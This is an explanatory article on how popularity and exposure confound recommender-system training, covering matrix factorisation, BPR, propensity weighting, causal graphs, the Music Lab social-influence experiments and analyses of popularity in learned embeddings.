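# Confounding by popularity and exposure in recommender systems

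## How a recommender learns from clicks it helped to cause

A recommender system is software that picks which few items to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse, such as a shop's products or a streaming service's songs and films. Most recommenders learn from logs of what people clicked, watched or bought. But people can only click on items they are shown, and an earlier version of the recommender usually chose those items. A song with millions of plays may be very good, but it may also owe those plays to a service that kept putting it at the top of the page, or to listeners who tried it because the play count was high.

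A recommender that cannot distinguish these will treat exposure (an item being shown to a user, whether or not the user responds) as preference. It will then recommend the song more often, collect more plays and train on those plays. Part of this problem is what statisticians call confounding, in which a common cause makes two things move together and an analyst mistakes one for the effect of the other. Popularity is the usual suspected cause, since it can bring an item both more exposure and more clicks from the people who see it.

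### From a log to a score

Each line of a log records a user, an item and what the user did. The log can be arranged as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, where the filled cells hold values such as star ratings or numbers of plays. Nearly all the cells are empty, because each user tries only a small fraction of the catalogue. The recommender has to predict the missing values.

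Matrix factorisation makes the guess by describing every user and every item with a short list of numbers, called a vector (also a representation or embedding). *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) mentions 20 to 100 numbers per vector but explains the idea with two. One axis runs from serious films to escapist ones, the other from films aimed at women to films aimed at men. A film's numbers give its position on these axes, and a user's numbers describe their taste along each axis. The method scores a film for a user by multiplying their two numbers on each axis and adding the products, a sum called the inner product of the two vectors. A user at (2, −1) and a film at (1.5, 0.5) give 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A film at (−1, 1) gives −3 for the same user, so it ranks lower.

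Nobody labels the axes. Training searches for whatever numbers best reproduce the filled cells:

$$\min_{p,\,q} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{filled}} \left(r_{ui} - q_i^{\top} p_u\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\|q_i\|^2 + \|p_u\|^2\right)$$

$r_{ui}$ is the rating that user $u$ gave item $i$, $p_u$ is the user's vector, and $q_i$ is the item's vector. The term with $\lambda$ penalises large values in the vectors, which keeps the model from memorising the log. The sum includes only filled cells, so whatever determined which cells were filled also affects the vectors.

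Koren and colleagues add a separate number for how far each item's ratings tend to be above or below average. In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets half a star more, and a critical user called Joe gives 0.3 less than most people, so the estimate for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9 before the model accounts for how well the film matches his tastes. That half star could reflect a better film or a more famous one, and the fit can't distinguish between them.

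Inner-product scoring is still common. Many current systems compute the vectors with two neural networks, one for users and one for items. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) describes these "two-tower" models as widely used at large scale because a site can compute all its item vectors in advance. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) contrasts them with a newer design in which a language model generates the identifier of the next product. The newer models also train on logs of past interactions, so changing the architecture does not by itself correct for a misleading log.

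### Silence as a weak "no"

Few people bother to rate things. Most logs therefore hold implicit feedback, meaning behaviour such as clicks, views and purchases, from which the system has to infer a liking. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, met the problem while building a recommender for television. Someone who never watched a show may dislike it, or may not know that it exists. Dropping the empty cells is no way out, because only positive examples would remain. Their solution is to enter a 0 in every empty cell and give it little weight:

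$$\min_{p,\,q} \sum_{\text{all } u,i} c_{ui}\left(y_{ui} - q_i^{\top} p_u\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_u\|p_u\|^2 + \sum_i\|q_i\|^2\right), \qquad c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$$

Now $y_{ui}$ is 1 if the user watched the show and 0 otherwise, and $r_{ui}$ counts how many times they watched it. With $\alpha = 40$, a value that worked well in their experiments, one full viewing has 41 times the weight of an empty cell. But empty cells vastly outnumber filled ones, and each one lowers its item's score a little.

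Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR* (Bayesian Personalized Ranking), train on comparisons instead. If a user clicked item $i$ and did not click item $j$, they assume that the user prefers $i$ to $j$. Training then maximises

$$\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma\left(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj}\right) - \lambda\|\Theta\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{ui}$ is the score of item $i$ for user $u$, for instance an inner product, $\Theta$ stands for all the numbers in the model, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. (With the sign reversed this is the BPR loss.) Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that unclicked items are a mixture of things the user doesn't want and things the user might want later. They also notice that an item with many clicks turns up as the winner in a great many comparisons and can dominate the training. They treat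 this as an obstacle to fast convergence and get round it by drawing comparisons at random, but a popular item still wins most of the comparisons it appears in.

### Two equally good items

Suppose a site has 1,000 users and two items, A and B, of equal quality. Quality here means how much users would value an item if its popularity were hidden and all items were equally visible. For each item, 20% of the users who see it click on it. The site's exposure policy, the rule that decides which items each user sees, shows A to 900 randomly chosen users and B to the other 100. The log then records 180 clicks on A and 20 on B.

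A model that ignores exposure divides both counts by 1,000 and estimates 18% for A and 2% for B, although the items are equally good. The two refinements above also put A far ahead. Their fits are easy to work out if each item has a single score instead of a vector and there are no penalty terms. Weighting clicks 41 to 1, as Hu and colleagues do, gives 90% for A and about 46% for B. Under BPR, 180 users count as preferring A to B and 20 as preferring B to A, so the fitted probability that A beats B is 90%.

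The repair is to divide each estimate by the share of users who saw the item: 0.18 / 0.9 = 20%, and 0.02 / 0.1 = 20%. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, state the assumption that licenses this:

$$P(\text{click}_{ui}) = \theta_{ui} \cdot \gamma_{ui}$$

The first factor is the chance that user $u$ sees item $i$, and the second is the chance that the item is relevant to that user. Dividing their product by the first leaves the second. This is the simplest case of propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability that a user's response to an item is recorded. Even when the correction works, the estimate is less precise for an item that few users saw. B's 20% rests on 100 viewers and has a standard error of 4 percentage points, against 1.3 for A. Saito and colleagues also treat exposure as missing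 from the log, so in practice the propensity has to be estimated.

Now suppose the site shows a click count beside each item. People take A's high count as a recommendation, and the click rate among those who see A rises to 25%, while B's stays at 20%. The log now holds 225 clicks on A, so the unadjusted estimate is 22.5%, and dividing by 0.9 gives 25%. The two items are still equally good, but their corrected estimates now differ. Of A's 225 clicks, 45 come from conformity, which is choosing an item because others have chosen it. These clicks look the same in the log as the other 180, and a formula with one factor for exposure and one for relevance can't account for them separately.

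The 25% figure is a good forecast of whether one more randomly chosen person would click on A if the site showed it with its click count. But it is a bad measure of A's quality, so a designer has to decide whether the recommender needs to predict clicks or measure quality.

### Seeing an item and being shown it

Cavenaghi and Stella (2024), in *The Importance of Causality in Decision Making*, argue that recommendation is a decision, though the field usually frames it as prediction. Unlike a prediction, a recommendation changes what the user sees, so the system needs to estimate what the user would do if it showed a given item. Zhu, Ma and Li (2023), in *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*, point out that an ordinary model instead estimates the response to expect given that the user happened to see the item. The fact that the user saw it is itself informative, because the item may have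 been popular or an earlier model may have predicted a click.

The notation for this difference comes from causal inference. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, write $P(Y=y \mid X=x)$ for the probability of $y$ among cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$, and $P(Y=y \mid do(X=x))$ for the probability of $y$ if someone sets $X$ to $x$ for everyone. In their example, ice cream sales rise with violent crime because both rise in hot weather. Low sales therefore predict low crime, but closing every ice cream shop would not change the amount of crime.

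A causal graph makes such a story explicit by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the site with visible counts, each case is a user-item pair. Let $X$ be whether the site shows the item to the user, $Y$ whether the user clicks, and $Z$ whether the item is popular. One arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$, because users can't click on what they can't see. Another runs from $Z$ to $X$, because the site shows popular items more often, and a third from $Z$ to $Y$, because people copy each other. $Z$ is then a confounder, a common cause of exposure and response. The route $X \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$ is called a backdoor path because it connects $X$ to $Y$ but begins with an arrow pointing into $X$. It therefore produces correlation between them that exposure did not cause.

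Setting $X$ by hand amounts to deleting every arrow that points into it, which closes the backdoor. An analyst with only a log can sometimes get the same result by calculation, if the log records enough variables to block every backdoor path and none of those variables is itself a consequence of $X$:

$$P(Y=y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y=y \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

The formula takes the click rates for popular and unpopular items separately, then averages the two, weighting each by its share of the whole catalogue rather than of the log. Users clicked in 245 of the 1,000 cases in which the site showed an item, or 24.5%. Popular and unpopular items each make up half the catalogue, so the formula gives ½ × 25% + ½ × 20% = 22.5%, which is the rate the site would see if it showed both items to everyone. If the site hides the counts, both calculations give 20%, because popularity then has no effect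 on clicks and there is no backdoor path.

Taste, like popularity, can open a backdoor, because real exposure policies aim items at the people likely to want them, so taste affects both exposure and clicks. Suppose that half the users are fans of B's genre and click on B 30% of the time, while the other half click 10% of the time, for an average of 20%. The site shows B to 80 fans and 20 others and collects 24 + 2 = 26 clicks. Dividing by the overall share exposed gives an estimate of 26%. Calculating the click rates for fans and non-fans separately and weighting them equally gives the correct 20%, but this only works if the system knows who the fans are and has shown B to some non-fans. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) add that a company can record such a fact but leave it out of the model, and end up no better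 off than if it had never recorded it.

Researchers disagree about where popularity belongs in the graph. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it could be seen as a product of the item's own attributes, but they follow the common practice of drawing it as a cause of exposure, and so as a confounder to average out. In the graph that Cavenaghi and Stella propose, choosing a film fixes all its features, and if the model leaves out popularity, the influence of popularity counts as part of the effect of recommending that film. Under Cavenaghi and Stella's graph, 25% is the right answer for A. Under Zhu and colleagues' graph, the right answer would be each item's click rate averaged over times when it was popular and times when it was obscure, which would be equal for A and B. That average can't be computed from the site's log, which has no data from times when A was obscure or B was popular.

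### Selection, confounding and the loop

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, collected more than 180 papers on biases in recommendation and found that different publications use "selection bias" to mean different things. The inconsistency persists in *PUID* (2026), a paper on hidden confounders, which attributes "confounding bias" to selection mechanisms and then, in the same sentence, calls it selection bias. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Opportunity of Causal Learning in Recommendation Systems*, insist on distinguishing selection bias from confounding bias.

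Selection bias arises because the recorded responses are not a random sample of all possible ones. The site with hidden counts has selection bias but no confounding, because chance alone decided who saw what. Its error comes entirely from counting 100 users who never saw A as having rejected A, and 900 who never saw B as having rejected B. Ratings can have selection bias too. Zhu and colleagues imagine two horror fans and two romance fans who each rate only films in their favourite genre, always with five stars. A model that predicts five stars for every film and every viewer fits that log perfectly but is useless for choosing what to recommend.

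Confounding needs a common cause, such as the visible click count or a taste that the exposure policy targets. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it, but showing items at random does, because chance then decides exposure and no arrow points into $X$. But Wu and colleagues note that randomising what people see does not by itself remove selection bias. If a site shows films at random but users rate only the ones they enjoyed, the ratings are still a skewed sample. Responses to randomly shown items (random-exposure data) are the usual check on a model trained on ordinary logs. They are scarce because the site has to give screen space to items it expects people to ignore.

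In a feedback loop, recommendations shape behaviour, and that behaviour trains the next recommender. Suppose the site retrains after each round and allocates exposure in proportion to its uncorrected estimates. With the counts hidden, the estimates are 18% and 2%, so A goes to 900 users again and B to 100. Each round produces the same log, which makes the accidental split of the first round permanent. With the counts visible, the ratio of A's exposure to B's grows by a quarter every round, from 9 to 1 to 11.25 to 1 after the first. After ten rounds it is about 84 to 1, and B reaches 12 users in 1,000.

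If the site divided clicks by exposure before each retraining, it would split exposure evenly from the second round on when the counts are hidden. With the counts visible and A's extra five points intact, A's share would settle at about 56%. But a site that shows everyone whichever item scores highest would stop showing B after the first round if it used the raw estimates. B would then get no clicks and have a propensity of zero, so reweighting later logs could not reveal that it was as good as A.

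## The Music Lab experiments: how far popularity measures quality

If a site has always promoted an item, its logs contain no record of how the item would have done without promotion. An experimenter can produce that record by running the same market several times from the same starting point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using a music website that became known as Music Lab.

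### One catalogue, eight histories

The site offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. A visitor picked a song from a menu, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it for free. Salganik and colleagues excluded bands that had toured widely or had many visits to their web page, so that earlier fame would not affect the results. A student-radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the bands on the final list.

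The site assigned visitors to groups at random. A fifth went to the independent condition, where the menu showed only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and visitors could see only their own world's counts. The worlds had the same songs and, apart from chance, the same kind of audience, so differences in songs or audience can't explain why a song did well in one world and badly in another.

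Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with different layouts. In the grid version (7,149 people), the site shuffled the songs' positions for each visitor, so the download count was the only sign of a song's popularity. In the sorted version (7,192 people), each world listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, so a popular song had both a high count and a prominent position. Visitors in the independent condition saw the same column in random order.

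The experiment measures a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent condition. This measure fits the earlier definition of quality well, but it is still an estimate. The independent group in the grid version made 1,578 downloads, or about 33 per song, so chance alone would move a typical song's share by about a sixth. The measure also reflects the taste of one audience. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, call it "appeal" instead of quality. When they repeated the sorted version with 2,930 older and more international visitors, the new independent shares correlated at only 0.37 with the old ones.

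### What the visible counts did

People used the counts to decide what to try. Salganik and Watts report that in the grid version, visitors who saw counts had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song at the time and about a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the sorted version, the figures were almost 50% and about 5%. Extra listeners bring extra downloads, which raise the count and attract more listeners. Sociologists use the term cumulative advantage for this process, in which success makes further success more likely, whatever caused the initial success.

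Salganik and colleagues measured two consequences. For inequality they used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and approaches 1 when a single song has them all. For unpredictability they took the difference in a song's market share between two worlds and averaged it over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs:

$$U = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\left(\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\left|m_{ij}-m_{ik}\right|\right)$$

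Here $m_{ij}$ is song $i$'s share of the downloads in world $j$. The independent condition had only one group, so the researchers split it in half at random 1,000 times and compared the halves.

Success was more unequal in all 16 worlds than in the matching independent condition, and it was less predictable in both versions. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the sorted version than in the grid, although a gap that large had roughly a 6% probability of arising by chance.

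The table also includes two correlations from *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzed the original data.

| | Grid, random positions | List sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, independent condition | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Correlation between a song's share in a world and its share in the independent condition | 0.74 | 0.56 |
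| Correlation between a song's share among a world's first 30 visitors and its share among later ones | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Based on the squared correlations with the independent condition, measured quality was associated with about 55% of the variation in success in the grid and 31% in the sorted list. Some of the remaining variation is due to error in the measure of quality. But in the sorted list, the first 30 visitors were a better guide to a song's eventual success than the whole independent group of more than 1,400 people, whereas in the grid they were a much worse guide.

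The same song could rank very differently from one world to another. In the essay *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Watts recounts that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. Popularity still carried information about quality. The best songs rarely did badly, the worst rarely did well, and a song in the top five for quality had a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for success, about five times what luck alone would give it.

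Forecasting the actual market shares was harder. Salganik and Watts compared two forecasts for the worlds of the sorted version. One gave every song an equal share, and the other used the shares from the independent condition. The second forecast had only 16% less total error than the first. Some of the remaining error was more about how big the hits were than which songs became hits, because visible counts turned modest differences in quality into large differences in success. With the older audience, the second forecast reduced the error by 38%. Those visitors listened to about twice as many songs each, which gave good songs more chances to be heard. But results from a world with one audience were nearly useless for forecasting a world with the other. They reduced the error by 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the other.

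### Turning the chart upside down

If songs gain listeners because they already look popular, a false chart might eventually become accurate. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested this with 12,207 participants and another market of songs by unknown bands. Visitors saw the songs' true popularity inverted, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular and vice versa.

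For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) summarises the other findings: the best songs recovered their popularity in the long run, popularity became a poorer guide to appeal, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Downloads probably fell because visitors who started with the apparent hits heard songs they didn't much like and left. A bad ranking can therefore reduce total downloads as well as redistribute them.

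### Why some songs recover and others stay stuck

Whether the better song ends up more popular depends on how people copy each other. Suppose there are two songs, A and B, and 60% of the people who ignore download counts choose B, but B has only 10% of the downloads so far. Half of the new visitors ignore the counts. If each of the others copies a randomly chosen earlier download, B gets ½ × 60% + ½ × 10% = 35% of the new downloads. That is more than its current share, so its share keeps rising towards 60%. But if the others all choose whichever song is in the lead, B gets only ½ × 60% = 30% and stays behind permanently. A list sorted by popularity pushes people towards copying the leader, because it's the first song they see.

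Recovery can also be extremely slow. If a fraction $s$ of visitors copy random earlier downloads, the expected gap between B's share and 60% shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-(1-s)}$, where $n$ is the total number of downloads. Halving the gap takes four times as many downloads when half the visitors copy, and about a thousand times as many when 90% do. If everyone copies, B's share no longer tends towards 60%. If both songs start with one download, B's long-run share is equally likely to be any figure between 0 and 100%. An analyst who saw only that market could easily mistake the stable share for a preference.

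Van de Rijt's *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how the better option can climb from a small minority into the lead when enough people resist the crowd and choose it, giving others a reason to do the same. The Music Lab data contain signs of this. Hashemi and colleagues split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. The later half was closer in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the sorted list. Salganik and Watts had concluded that a longer run would have changed little, because inequality and unpredictability levelled off. The two findings are compatible, since a slow recovery looks almost flat over 700 visitors.

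Hashemi and colleagues also ran the design with language models in place of people. Agents built on 13 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. On average, their choices moved much further from the independent ranking than people's did, and in sorted lists they did not consistently correct themselves. The more capable models' choices moved less. The songs and the task differed from the human version, so the comparison is loose, but the result is a reason for caution about popularity counts that come partly from software agents.

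### What one log leaves out

In Music Lab, comparing the independent condition with the grid isolates the effect of seeing download counts. Comparing the grid with the sorted list shows what happens when more popular songs also get better positions, and comparing worlds shows how much of a song's success was luck. A company's click log is equivalent to a single world. It has a stable ranking and clear winners, but the ranking alone is not enough to separate the effect of quality from those of conformity, position and early luck. Salganik and Watts call the ratio of signal to noise in real cultural markets "an open question". A model that uses a click log to split popularity into quality and conformity therefore needs a further assumption or another source of data.

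Krumme and colleagues, whose analysis Epstein and colleagues review, found that the Music Lab counts influenced which songs people listened to but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If conformity affects only the first choice, downloads per listen would measure quality even when counts are visible, and a recommender could similarly train on what people finish or keep instead of what they click. The raw totals make this less certain. In the sorted version, 40% of listens led to a download in the worlds with counts and 38% in the independent condition, but with the older audience the figures were 19% and 14%. Either the counts led the older visitors to better songs, or they made the same songs seem more worth having.

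Evidence from a working website suggests that other people's ratings have some influence on judgement itself. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly manipulated ratings on a social news site. They found that a fake positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, while users tended to correct fake negative ones. Taylor (2013) explains that they had to randomise because an item with high ratings today may get high ratings tomorrow simply by being good.

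### How far the results carry over

The conditions in Music Lab made people easy to influence. Nobody knew the songs, the downloads were free, and the median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none. People may rely less on the crowd when they already know an artist or are about to spend money. Salganik and colleagues, however, expected real markets to show more influence, because marketing and media attention add to it. The news-site experiment partly addresses the concern that Music Lab was unrepresentative, since it took place on a site that people already used, but voting there was also free and took little effort.

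The size of the catalogue matters too. Antenore and colleagues found no effect of social influence in a laboratory version with ten songs. Epstein and colleagues attributed this to participants having time to try every song, which left them little need to rely on other people's choices. Users of a recommender can't try everything in its catalogue, so the 48-song experiment is closer to their situation.

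More seriously, the sorted version changed position and popularity together. Visitors in its independent condition favoured songs near the top even though the order was random, and Hogg and Lerman later estimated that position has twice the effect of social influence. The sorted results therefore overstate conformity, though the grid results don't have this flaw. Epstein and colleagues avoided the problem in another way, in an experiment with pictures of AI-generated hybrid animals, 549 voters and 16 worlds. Their lists put the animals with the most votes first whether or not voters could see the counts. Showing the counts, and enlarging each picture in line with its votes, still increased inequality and unpredictability. They recruited fewer people than planned and changed their measure of unpredictability during the study, so the inequality result is firmer.

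Everyone in a Music Lab world saw songs ranked by the same rule, if the songs were ranked at all, whereas a recommender ranks items differently for each user. The rule strongly affects which products succeed. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyses a mathematical model of a similar market in which the site ranks products by quality. Social influence then helps the best product, which ends up with the entire market, and the outcome is largely predictable. But a site can use that rule only if it already knows the quality of its products, and a recommender's estimates of quality from past clicks can still reflect an item's early luck.

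## MovieLens and Douban models: how popularity enters the learned vectors

An item's early luck can affect later rankings only if the recommender records it, and most recommenders record it in the item's vector. Two research groups have studied how popularity enters these vectors, using models trained on public data from the film-rating site MovieLens, the Chinese review site Douban and several other services. Both found that popularity lies mainly along a single direction in what a model learns, but they disagree about why.

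### How clicks add up

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, trace the process through the BPR loss and its comparisons of clicked and unclicked items. For each comparison, training moves the clicked item's vector a short way towards the user's vector, which raises the score, and moves the unclicked item's vector a short way in the opposite direction. The size of the step depends on how badly the model currently ranks the pair. Early in training the model ranks every pair about equally badly, so each click pulls with about the same force. The total pull on item $i$ is then proportional to

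$$\sum_{u \in U_i} p_u = n_i\,\bar{p}_i$$

where $U_i$ is the set of users who clicked the item, $n_i$ is their number and $\bar{p}_i$ is the average of their vectors. If training picks the unclicked items at random, every item gets about the same number of pushes, so for a popular item the pulls win easily.

Training pulls an item's vector in the direction of $\bar{p}_i$, the average vector of the users who clicked it, and pulls harder when the click count $n_i$ is larger. When thousands of people with varied tastes click an item, their average is close to the average of all users, so training pulls popular items strongly in roughly the same direction. A niche item has a few clickers with similar tastes, so it is pulled weakly, in a direction that reflects those tastes.

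This argument assumes that the average user vector isn't zero, because otherwise the hits would have no common direction to move in. Liu and colleagues assume that the random starting values leave a small average and that its direction stays fairly stable early in training. The argument also assumes that a hit's audience is representative of all users. The vector of a film popular only with teenagers would move towards the average teenager's vector instead.

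Liu and colleagues find the common direction in a trained model by taking the average vector of the most popular 5% of items, subtracting the average vector of the least popular 5%, and scaling the result to length 1. They call this the popularity direction and measure how far each item's vector extends along it. In a model trained on MovieLens-1M, a set of about a million film ratings, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the item's popularity. The definition guarantees that the top 5% extend further than the bottom 5% on average, but it doesn't require distance to rise with popularity among the other 90% of items.

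### A hit and a niche item

Suppose 50 of 100 users have the vector (1, 1) and the other 50 have (1, −1), so the average user vector is (1, 0). Forty users from each half click a hit, and ten users from the first half click a niche item. If an item's vector is the sum of its clickers' vectors, the hit's vector is (80, 0) and the niche item's is (10, 10). The first number is the item's click count, because every user's vector starts with 1. The second number shows which half of the users the item appeals to.

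For a user in the first half, the inner product is 80 for the hit and 20 for the niche item, so the hit ranks first. Cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, reverses the order. It is 1, the maximum, for the niche item and about 0.71 for the hit.

Whether the inner product or the cosine gives the better ranking depends on who saw each item. Suppose all 100 users saw both items. Then 80% of the first half clicked the hit and 20% clicked the niche item, so the inner-product scores of 80 and 20 are exactly right and the cosine ranking is wrong. Now suppose everyone saw the hit, but only the ten users who clicked the niche item saw it. All of its viewers liked it, so it should probably rank first for the rest of that half, unless the site chose those ten because they were unusually keen. Both cases produce the same clicks and the same vectors, so a long vector in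 the popularity direction is not enough to prove confounding.

Estimating exposure from the click counts doesn't help, because the counts are the same in both cases. If everyone saw both items, the estimate would give the niche item an eighth of the hit's exposure, though the two had equal exposure. In *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) warn that estimates based on popularity tend to understate how often users see obscure items.

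Cosine similarity can also depend on popularity. *Do Similarity Measures Measure Similarity?*, a 2026 paper, examines cosines between items in the MovieLens data, calculated from the users the items have in common. Even apart from taste, popular items look more similar to other items than obscure ones do, because very active users interact with so many items. A recommender that adds up these similarities therefore gives popular items an advantage.

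### One user vector with two jobs

Training also moves the user's vector towards clicked items and away from the others. Liu and colleagues argue that popularity interferes with both movements. Suppose a user in the first half clicks three niche items at (10, 10) and the hit at (80, 0). The average of the four vectors is (27.5, 7.5), which points mostly in the popularity direction because the hit's vector is so long.

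The unclicked items push the other way. Their individual differences tend to cancel out in the average, leaving mainly their shared popularity. The user's vector therefore has to represent the user's taste and also offset the high scores that popular items would otherwise get. If training changes the user's first number from 1 to 0, the hit's score drops from 80 to 0 and the niche item's from 20 to 10. The niche item now ranks first, but every other hit with a similarly broad audience also loses its lead, including any that this user would have enjoyed.

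Liu and colleagues used vectors of 64 numbers in their main experiments, which should be enough to store a user's liking for popular things in one direction and the rest of their taste in the others. They argue mainly that training gets stuck at poor user vectors because each step mixes the two signals. Their evidence comes from adjusting the vectors after ordinary training.

### The main pattern in the table of scores

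Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, looked at the whole table of predicted scores, with a row for each user and a column for each item. A standard technique called singular value decomposition rewrites any table as a sum of simpler layers:

$$\hat{Y} = s_1 a_1 b_1^{\top} + s_2 a_2 b_2^{\top} + \dots$$

In each layer, $a_k$ has one number per user and $b_k$ has one number per item. The layer's entry for a user and an item is the product of their two numbers and the layer's strength $s_k$ (the singular value). The layers are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the first is the best single-layer approximation to the table.

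In the two-item example, the table has 50 rows of (80, 20) and 50 rows of (80, 0). The item numbers in its first layer are in the ratio 7.9 to 1, almost the same as the ratio of the click counts, 80 to 10. The first layer closely reflects the items' popularity because the rows have that popularity in common.

Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They trained three models (matrix factorisation and two graph-based models, LightGCN and XSimGCL) on MovieLens, Douban and the news site Globo, with three different losses. In every case, the cosine between the item numbers in the first layer, $b_1$, and the items' interaction counts was above 0.98. In the MovieLens and Douban data they counted every rating as a positive interaction, so popularity there means how many people rated an item, whether or not they liked it.

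They also proved a lower bound on the cosine, assuming that popularity follows a power law, in which the item ranked $g$ has interactions in proportion to $g^{-\alpha}$. The simplest form of the bound requires $\alpha$ to be above 2, which would give the top item more than 60% of all interactions. The top film in their MovieLens data has about 0.5%, so the simple bound doesn't explain the measured values, but the measurements don't depend on it. *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates*, a 2025 follow-up, points out that item popularity need not follow a power law and extends the theorem to other distributions.

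### Why small vectors and short training make it worse

A model can exaggerate differences in popularity as well as store them. On Douban, the most popular 20% of items account for 86.3% of interactions, but when Lin and colleagues used matrix factorisation, those items filled over 99.7% of the recommendation slots. The top 0.6% filled more than 63%.

Popular items would get somewhat more than their share of recommendations even if the model's predictions were perfect. If every user has a 60% chance of choosing A and a 40% chance of choosing B, a site with one slot per user gets the most clicks by showing A to everyone. A then gets 100% of the recommendations, although users would choose it only 60% of the time. An item's share of slots is therefore weak evidence of an error in the scores. Lin and colleagues provide better evidence from experiments that kept the data fixed and changed the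 model.

One of these varied how many numbers each vector contained on MovieLens. A model with $d$ numbers per vector can produce at most $d$ layers before any final rescaling of the scores, and the first layer is the most useful one to keep. With fewer numbers per vector, the first layer made up more of the total and the recommendations included more popular films. In the two-item example, the niche item should score 20 for one half of the users and 0 for the other, but with only the first layer it scores about 10 for everyone.

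The other experiment followed the layers over the course of training. The first layer grew quickly and the rest grew slowly, and many were still far from their final strength when training ended. Popularity bias was therefore worst at the start and declined as training went on. Lin and colleagues call this dimension collapse, because a model with many dimensions available behaves as if it had only a few. For a simple model trained in very small steps, they cite a formula for a layer's strength at time $t$:

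$$s_k(t) = \frac{s_k\,e^{2 s_k t}}{e^{2 s_k t} - 1 + s_k/s_k(0)}$$

Here $s_k$ is the final strength and $s_k(0)$ the starting strength. Suppose a popularity layer will end at 10, a taste layer will end at 1, and both start at 0.1. At $t = 0.5$ the popularity layer has reached 9.96 but the taste layer only 0.23. If training stops there, popularity is 43 times as strong as taste, instead of the 10 times it would be after full training.

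Engineers use short vectors to save memory, and they stop training early to save computing time and keep the model from memorising its log. Both choices weaken what the model learns about niche tastes more than what it learns about popularity, so two teams that use the same log but choose differently can end up with quite different amounts of popularity bias.

### Is the BPR loss to blame?

Liu and colleagues describe popularity bias as a geometric flaw built into BPR training. They contrast this with the view of popularity as an outside confounder, which underlies the later Kwai, Douban and Tencent experiments. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the bias is not specific to BPR. With matrix factorisation on Douban, the cosine was 0.993 under BPR and above 0.98 under the two other losses, which fit each cell of the table separately instead of comparing items in pairs.

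Cheng (2026), in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, reaches a similar conclusion for a fourth loss, softmax, which turns a user's scores for all items into probabilities that add up to 1. The best possible score is

$$\text{score}(c, i) = \log\frac{P(i \mid c)}{P(i)} + \log P(i) + a_c$$

where $c$ is the context, such as a user's history, $P(i)$ is the item's share of all interactions, and $a_c$ is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The first term measures how much the context raises the item's chances, and the second is popularity. Suppose item A normally gets 10% of views and item B gets 1%, and a certain history doubles the chances of both, to 20% and 2%. The first term is the same for both, but the second puts A ahead by $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

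Liu and colleagues explain well how BPR writes popularity into the vectors, but the cause is more general. Popularity is the strongest pattern in the log, and a model trained with any of these losses will learn to reproduce it, so switching from BPR to another loss wouldn't remove it. Whether the pattern comes from quality, exposure or conformity depends on how the site collected the log, and Cheng states explicitly that popularity in this formula mixes exposure and screen position with real preference.

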